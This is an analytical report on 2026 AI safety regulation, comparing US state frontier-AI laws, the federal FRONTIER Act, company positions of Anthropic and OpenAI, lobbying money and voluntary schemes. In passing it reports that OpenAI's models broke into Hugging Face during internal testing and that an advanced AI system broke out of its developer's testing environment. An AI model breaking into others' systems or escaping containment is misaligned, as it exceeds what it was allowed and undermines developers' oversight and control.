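Alarm seems to affect when governments act more than what they do. In the United States, it helped persuade a president who had called the dangers a hoax to sign a safety accord, but not to ask for a law. Japan's government cited public anxiety and passed a law without penalties. In the EU, concern about ChatGPT helped add duties to a bill already moving through the legislature. American supporters of regulation had no comparable federal bill well under way when alarm rose in 2026.

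#### The federal government and the states

Six governments are too few to distinguish between five explanations, especially when a government can have several motives at once. A comparison within the United States is more useful. California, New York and Illinois deal with the same companies as Congress, and their residents have read about the same incidents, yet all three states passed laws. Public alarm and the risk from the models therefore cannot explain the difference between these states and Congress.

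Political control is a more plausible explanation. Democrats governed all three states when these laws passed, while Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. Competition with China is also more of a federal concern, and Congress, unlike a state legislature, has to decide whether its law should override state laws. All these factors make federal legislation less likely, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. It does suggest that federal inaction depends heavily on who holds power, and could end sooner than if it depended on where AI companies are located.

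### Why rivals sign the same declarations

Governments that disagree about AI laws have still signed international statements about AI safety. According to MeriTalk, the EU and more than 80 countries signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, including the United States, Britain, China, Iran and Russia. The United States had refused to sign the declaration from the previous summit, held in Paris in 2025.

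The New Delhi text has no legal force, and its wording fits very different policies. It endorses "industry-led voluntary measures", which describes the American approach, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation", which the EU could take to include its AI Act. Neither the US nor the EU had to change its policies to sign. Signing also gave each government a place in later talks, where it could help write the next text instead of leaving that to rivals.

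Firmer rules are harder to negotiate. In summer 2026, G7 leaders met AI executives in Évian and the United Nations gathered its 193 members in Geneva, but the meetings revealed a growing divide between the United States and China, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, is more specific and has far fewer signatories. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had accepted outside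 audits under the White House accord six weeks earlier, so outside checks alone probably did not deter them from signing.

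## Which groups want voluntary schemes, and which want legislation?

On 25 August 2026 the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, wrote to a California senator to oppose SB 813, the state's optional audit scheme. Fifteen days later OpenAI, a member of the alliance, announced that it supported the bill.

Whether a group that lobbies over AI supports a law depends largely on whom the law covers and who checks compliance, so these groups do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of regulation.

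### What each group stands to gain or lose

| Group | Voluntary pledge | Optional audit | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | They keep control, but rivals may cheat | Evidence to show customers and courts | Expense and delay, but for rivals too |
| Smaller developers | Little cost and little say | A way to win trust, if they can afford it | Often exempt, until they grow |
| Open-model developers | They can go on publishing weights | Limited value, because users can alter the model | They cannot recall a model if a regulator orders it |
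| Trade associations | Members keep their flexibility | Courts and customers may come to expect one | More acceptable if it is the same in every state |
| Would-be auditors | Work only if companies choose to hire them | Official status, but uncertain demand | Guaranteed customers |
| Safety groups | A promise to hold companies to | Practice for auditors | Power to stop a dangerous model |
| Labour and consumer groups | No seat and no remedy | Possible evidence for lawsuits | Rights, if the law covers everyday harms |
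| State officials | No role | A modest role | Power under a state law, perhaps none under a federal one |

Some smaller developers worry that large companies would write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for federal legislation on 30 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam argued that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write them and shut everyone else out.

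Amodei and OpenAI both want mandatory AI rules to exempt smaller companies, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and its *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) report. Such a law would cost Argil nothing today. It would matter more to a start-up trying to become a frontier developer, because the start-up would have to begin paying for compliance just as its computing bills rose sharply.

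Developers of open models have an extra reason to resist binding law, because they cannot recall a model after releasing it. Nemitz (2026) writes in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* that OpenAI and Meta, which has published many open models, helped defeat California's SB 1047 in 2024. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

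Trade associations mostly want one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on small businesses. His complaint is reasonable for age-verification rules, one of his examples, but much weaker for frontier safety laws, which exempt small businesses.

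CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

Consumer groups and state officials want to keep state AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws.

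One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose bill would have made large developers publish safety plans. The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wants states to keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud. So some state officials are willing to give up part of their power, provided Congress passes a law first.

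### The fight over California's audit bills

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it, while a legislator carries it. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) lists the bill's other supporters as of 1 July. They included the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation; Eticas, which audits algorithms; Oakland Privacy, a privacy group; and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the list.

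Safety groups had good reason to support an optional audit even if they wanted a compulsory one. Legislators had repeatedly tried to require audits, including in an early version of SB 53, but had dropped the requirement or the bill had stalled. Industry groups argued that hardly anyone was qualified to do the work. CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other groups called the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405, the companion bill on auditors. If California built up a profession of competent auditors, opponents of compulsory audits would lose that argument.

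TechNet, another technology trade group, signed that letter complaining that AI auditing lacked standards. It then opposed SB 813, which would have had a state commission write standards, on the grounds that other states might write different ones. The Business Software Alliance later objected that California should not designate auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed audits. Each objection is reasonable alone, but a state that accepted them all could not require audits or approve auditors, because each step would have to wait for the other.

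The Chamber said it would oppose SB 813 unless legislators amended it. It argued that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport, and that the bill did not explain what legal force the standards would have. Encode, a safety group, feared that the governor would control the commission, and it persuaded the bill's author to let legislative leaders appoint two of the members.

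On 24 August legislators removed the commission, along with its power to set standards, and stated explicitly that audits were optional. These changes met the Chamber's main objection and left Encode's victory without effect. Workers and civil society groups also lost the seats that the earlier draft had reserved for them.

The Business Software Alliance welcomed these changes in its letter the next day but still opposed the bill. It feared that companies might feel they needed an audit in case someone sued, because courts could take one into account. It asked legislators to state that skipping an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The fear is plausible, but that pressure also makes an optional audit worth having, because without it the companies that most need an audit would be the least likely to get one.

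The association supports some binding law. It supports a government requirement for companies with high-risk AI to run risk-management programmes and assess the effects of their systems, but the companies would do most of the checking themselves.

OpenAI may have differed from its trade association because the association has more than 40 members, most of which sell business software and do not build frontier models. The arrangement could also be convenient, since a member can take credit for supporting a bill while its association lobbies against it. Evidence that OpenAI had tried to change the association's position would count against this second explanation.

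OpenAI's endorsement of SB 813 is weak evidence of its views, because it came on 9 September, after the legislature had passed the bill and on the day Newsom signed it. OpenAI also endorsed SB 1119, which would require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. That endorsement is stronger evidence, because the bill would impose a duty and was still awaiting Newsom's decision.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their positions

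In March 2024, Anthropic expected some form of third-party testing to eventually become a legal requirement. But it thought nobody yet knew what the tests should measure, and it wanted industry, government and academics to try out a system first.

In June 2025, Amodei was still asking only for a federal transparency standard, under which developers would publish their plans for testing models and reducing risks. He also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports his argument that companies might stop disclosing such plans voluntarily as their models became more powerful.

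A year later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went much further. It called for compulsory third-party testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and for the government to have the power to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. Amodei explained that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had since made the risks clear enough to write rules about.

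In his essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei goes further and proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. According to Diario TI, regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.

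Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Between 2024 and 2026, then, Amodei changed his mind about when testing should become law and how much power regulators should have, but not about whether it should become law.

OpenAI changed its position more sharply. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 it proposed that any federal requirements be entirely voluntary, according to *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). It also opposed SB 53. But by the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supported state efforts to align around SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois.

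Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request in August, weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face. In September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, OpenAI said it had reconsidered some state bills because of a recent jump in capabilities.

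That may be true, but OpenAI also had less to lose by supporting the law than before. SB 53 was already in force, and Illinois had passed legislation requiring audits of large developers, so OpenAI would have to pay for an audit even if California's remained optional.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, had raised $140 million by about the end of July 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future's backers included executives at OpenAI, the data company Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

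Companies spent far less on lobbying Congress and federal agencies directly. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Leading the Future had raised about 24 times their combined total. These figures come from an opinion article hostile to the industry, but readers can check them against the reports that super PACs and lobbyists must file with the federal government.

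Supporters of regulation also had funding. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future had raised seven times that amount by the summer.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Common Dreams reports that Lehane helped establish Leading the Future, and he later wrote OpenAI's call for mandatory rules. Executives can spend their own money on causes their company does not support, but legislators who hear OpenAI ask for rules also know that some of its leaders have helped fund a campaign against candidates who support regulation.

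In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The industry's money may still have had an effect, since a super PAC can support candidates in both parties and may care most about a few primaries. At least one candidate, Fiefia, won after a fight with the White House over AI safety, beating a sitting state senator in June by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent.

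### Why would a company ask for a law?

A company might support legislation because it worries about AI, wants to bind its rivals, or hopes a weak federal law will replace stricter state ones.

| Explanation | Behaviour that would support it | Behaviour that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about risk | Supporting rules that cost the company more than its rivals | Opposing rules aimed at its own weaknesses |
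| Binding rivals | Supporting only rules it can meet more cheaply than they can | Supporting a rule that hurts it most |
| Replacing state rules | Dropping support for a federal bill once states can go further | Continuing to support it |

The first two are hard to separate because a company sincerely worried about AI should also want rules that bind its rivals. Amodei argues that a single company that ignored its promises could endanger the public.

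Critics have pointed out that Anthropic would benefit from regulation. Freedom Bunker reports one reaction that contrasted Google's possible progress towards self-improving AI with Amodei's demand that the government stop it. Ojha replies in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, and kept making them once Anthropic led. That is evidence against the idea that Anthropic began to support regulation only after it took the lead. But Anthropic may still have wanted to restrain its rivals, because a company that is behind can also gain from a law that slows the leader.

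The proposed waiting period is better evidence of real concern. Anthropic uses Claude to write more than 80 per cent of the code it adds to its systems, so it would lose a lot by keeping its newest model out of research for two or three months. If its rivals relied less on their own models, the rule would hurt Anthropic most, and its support would be a good sign that the concern is real. Outsiders can't tell without comparable figures from the other companies. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, so it is asking the law to impose at least 46 days more than it has been willing to accept alone.

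OpenAI also asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI's own models had just done this to Hugging Face. The request could reflect concern about risk, but it could also reflect a fourth motive, repairing a damaged reputation before selling shares to the public.

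The third explanation has a precedent. Brennan and colleagues describe how several technology companies began to say they supported regulation in 2019, when they faced calls to ban facial recognition in policing and other sensitive areas. With Microsoft's support, Washington state then passed a law that provided for optional audits and left police free to use the technology. Brennan and colleagues feared that Amodei's 2025 transparency proposal could lead to something similar at the federal level.

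Amodei now says a federal law should mainly set a floor and let states go further, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. However, the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October would have overridden some state laws, and the company promised to rewrite that part after a backlash (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). OpenAI has promised to support state legislation only "until Congress acts", which leaves open what it would want afterwards.

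In November, Representative Lori Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers, to leave stricter state laws in force. This may soon provide a clearer test of companies' motives. If a company liked the original bill but lobbies against the new version, it probably cared most about escaping state rules. Private drafts and lobbying records will be more useful evidence than essays, because they show what a company asks for when it does not expect the public to read it.

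## When do voluntary schemes become law, last or lapse?

California, New York and Illinois made published safety frameworks compulsory for large AI developers between September 2025 and July 2026. President Joe Biden's attempt to give legal force to the 2023 White House commitments lasted less than 15 months. Federal model testing has never been compulsory, but it has continued under both Biden and Donald Trump.

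### Three state laws from one template

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and impose their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois closely followed the definitions and structure of the two earlier laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

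The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or violent crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users in separate incidents would not meet this definition.

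Under all three laws, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before releasing it, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. The table draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
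|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year, from January 2027 |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

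In early December 2026, only California's law was in force. The penalties are small for large developers, for whom a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

New York's legislature originally passed a much tougher bill in June 2025. It would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

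SB 315 requires the kind of audit that California's legislators removed from SB 53 before passing it. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The audit reviews compliance, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other. The state Attorney General, who enforces the Act, routinely gets only a redacted copy of the report.

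Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", Capitol News Illinois reported. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's similar bill failed after the White House objected, but he plans to reintroduce it next session, according to Keith.

### Did lawmakers copy companies or go further?

| Legal duty | Did a voluntary practice come first? | What did lawmakers add? |
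|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, from 2023 | A penalty for departing from it; companies still write the content |
| Report on each new model | Yes, and the 2023 commitments included one | Minimum contents and a deadline |
| Incident reports | Barely; companies had agreed only to "work toward" sharing information | Fixed deadlines and a state office to receive the reports |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Not in the White House or Seoul commitments | A ban on retaliation |
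| Annual audit | Only just; METR carried out the first audit of a frontier developer in March 2026 | A yearly duty, with required contents for the report |

Lawmakers copied company practices most in the areas where companies had already done the most. They let developers decide how much risk was acceptable and focused on making them keep their commitments. They went furthest beyond what companies were already doing on incidents and audits, where there was little established practice to copy.

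Companies were divided, and some support came late. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI opposed it. By June 2026, about a month before Pritzker signed SB 315, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supported all five duties in the table, including annual audits. But its incident-reporting duty covered only "deployed models". That wording could miss incidents like the one the following month, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

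Lawmakers can also protect companies from liability if they follow a voluntary practice. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from February, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to either publish both a safety protocol and a transparency report, agree to be bound by EU safety requirements, or sign a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A merely careless developer could therefore have avoided liability by publishing documents that most of its competitors already published.

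### What lapsed

In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial supplies, to make developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations report on their training, security and safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make these reports routine, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

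Trump did not need a vote in Congress to do this. The 2023 commitments survived, at least on paper, and OpenAI still listed them in June 2026 as one of the building blocks for a federal framework. But a promise with no end date and no one checking it can stop affecting what companies do long before anyone withdraws it.

Australia's experience shows that a planned move from voluntary rules to law can fail even without a change of government. In September 2024 the government published a voluntary AI safety standard with ten "guardrails", and on the same day it began consulting on compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI. Nine of the ten were the same in both lists. The tenth voluntary guardrail was about consulting the people affected, whereas the tenth compulsory one would have required companies to have their compliance assessed. In October 2025 the government replaced the standard with shorter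 voluntary guidance. That December it dropped the plan for compulsory guardrails and decided to rely mainly on existing laws.

Statutes don't always last either. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports a privacy group's complaint that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. Still, a statute is harder to undo than an executive order, because the legislature has to vote for the change, as Colorado's did.

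### What survived a change of government

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to federal testing in August 2024, under Biden, and their agreements carried over when Trump's officials renamed the testing centre. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, an online reference, also lists later agreements with Microsoft and xAI. In Britain, a Conservative government established the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept it.

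These arrangements probably lasted because both sides gained from them and neither needed a legislature's permission. Developers got expert advice, some of it based on secret information, and governments got an early look at powerful models. Each new government also removed "safety" from the name of the body it had inherited, which let it present testing as a matter of security or competitiveness.

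In 2025 the American centre published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, but no longer published reports on American developers' models like those from 2024. Those reports had been useful mainly to outsiders. A practice that survives because it suits companies and officials may lose the parts that mainly benefit others.

Company safety frameworks also survived the change of president, because no president had created them. The Seoul commitments already called for such frameworks by then, and the EU's code began to in July 2025. But a company can keep its framework and drop the strictest promise in it, as Anthropic did when it removed its promise to pause.

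### The contest in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The state lawmakers who wrote to Congress to oppose the preemption were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

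Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

The bill has three tiers. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents. A developer would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO if its revenue exceeded $5 billion and its spending exceeded $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in this top tier.

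Counting spending would bring in some companies that the states' revenue test misses. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could be subject to the federal requirements if it had spent $2 billion on AI. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

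The IVO would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, which Illinois's auditors need not do. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the flexibility of licensing assessors instead of writing technical standards into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that companies would still weigh the harms and benefits of a risky release themselves.

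The bill would, however, let the Commerce Secretary overrule a company in some cases. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order, and for 90 days at a time after that, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That limit might not prevent a repeat of the June 2026 export controls, because the Commerce Secretary justified them on other grounds, citing foreign military intelligence.

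#### Ceiling or floor?

The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targeted. Developers would keep similar duties under federal law, so the main loss would be the states' power to add new ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that this preemption, unlike the three-year freeze in the June draft, had no end date.

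In July, Trahan praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard". On 19 November, after the elections, she released an outline that would instead make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed, Broadband Breakfast reports. If the law required companies to report incidents within five days, it would override California's 15-day deadline but leave New York's 72-hour deadline in place. It is less clear what would happen to a state law with a shorter deadline that covered fewer kinds of incident, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

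According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

#### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft, October | OpenAI's blueprint, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audits, plus licensed IVOs for the largest developers | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Yearly audits, certified technical assessors, and government tests before release |
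| Who could stop a model? | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if the department asked | No one; government testers could only recommend changes |
| State laws on frontier safety | Overridden | Partly overridden | Overridden |

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

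Critics considered the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock argued that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite the preemption wording because it was "not precise enough". The change would not address the objections about unlicensed evaluators or the difficulty of blocking a model.

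Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, since the government had shut down its best models in June without publishing its evidence. But the draft is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month. In a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he compared AI models to aeroplanes and wanted the government to block models that did not meet high safety standards. An aircraft maker must show that a new design is safe before passengers can fly in it, whereas Anthropic's draft would make the government prove that a model was about to cause a disaster.

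Under the approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states would develop similar laws first, then Congress would adopt the common elements and override state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published the plan the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

The plan would also make federal testing compulsory for the most capable models. But if the testing centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The centre could often miss its deadlines unless Congress gave it much more than its current $10 million a year.

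OpenAI praises states as policy laboratories, but its plan would stop them from trying new rules on frontier safety. If Congress had adopted California's rules and overridden state laws in late 2025, Illinois could not have added its audit requirement.

#### The votes in January

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The House could pass a Democratic version without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan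 interest in frontier safety but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, deadlock in Congress left American developers with mostly voluntary rules. Now deadlock leaves the state laws in force unless courts strike them down, so companies that want a single national standard have more reason to accept a strict federal bill.

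### Do voluntary schemes prepare the way for law or delay it?

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes company frameworks as "voluntary, self-authored and self-enforced" and proposes moving to full regulation in phases. Supporters can point to SB 53, whose findings cite existing company practice. California's legislators could see what a framework contained and which companies had failed to publish enough, so they could base a legal duty on what companies were already doing.

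To show that voluntary schemes delayed legislation, critics would need evidence that lawmakers would otherwise have acted sooner. SB 53 took effect about two and a half years after the first White House commitments. In that time, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, not that voluntary promises were enough. Australia is a better example of delay, because companies there had a voluntary standard while the government considered a compulsory one and then abandoned it. But the government might have dropped its plan even without the voluntary standard, for fear of discouraging investment.

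There is stronger evidence that voluntary practice influences what a law contains. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases and kept duties that leading developers were mostly already carrying out. The theory that companies regulate themselves to forestall legislation may therefore apply to individual clauses, and companies may accept a transparency law partly because it makes limits on risk less likely. By contrast, the EU settled the main duties in its AI Act in December 2023, when very few companies had published frameworks, and gave regulators power to take a model off the market. But lobbying or doubts about how to measure risk could explain the weaker American laws just as well.

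Basing a law on modest promises is less of a problem if legislators can keep strengthening it. Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53, and in November 2026 California officials recommended compulsory verification and emergency shutdown powers. If Congress set a federal floor, states could keep adding requirements like these. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead let only Congress strengthen these duties, and Congress has yet to pass a frontier safety law.
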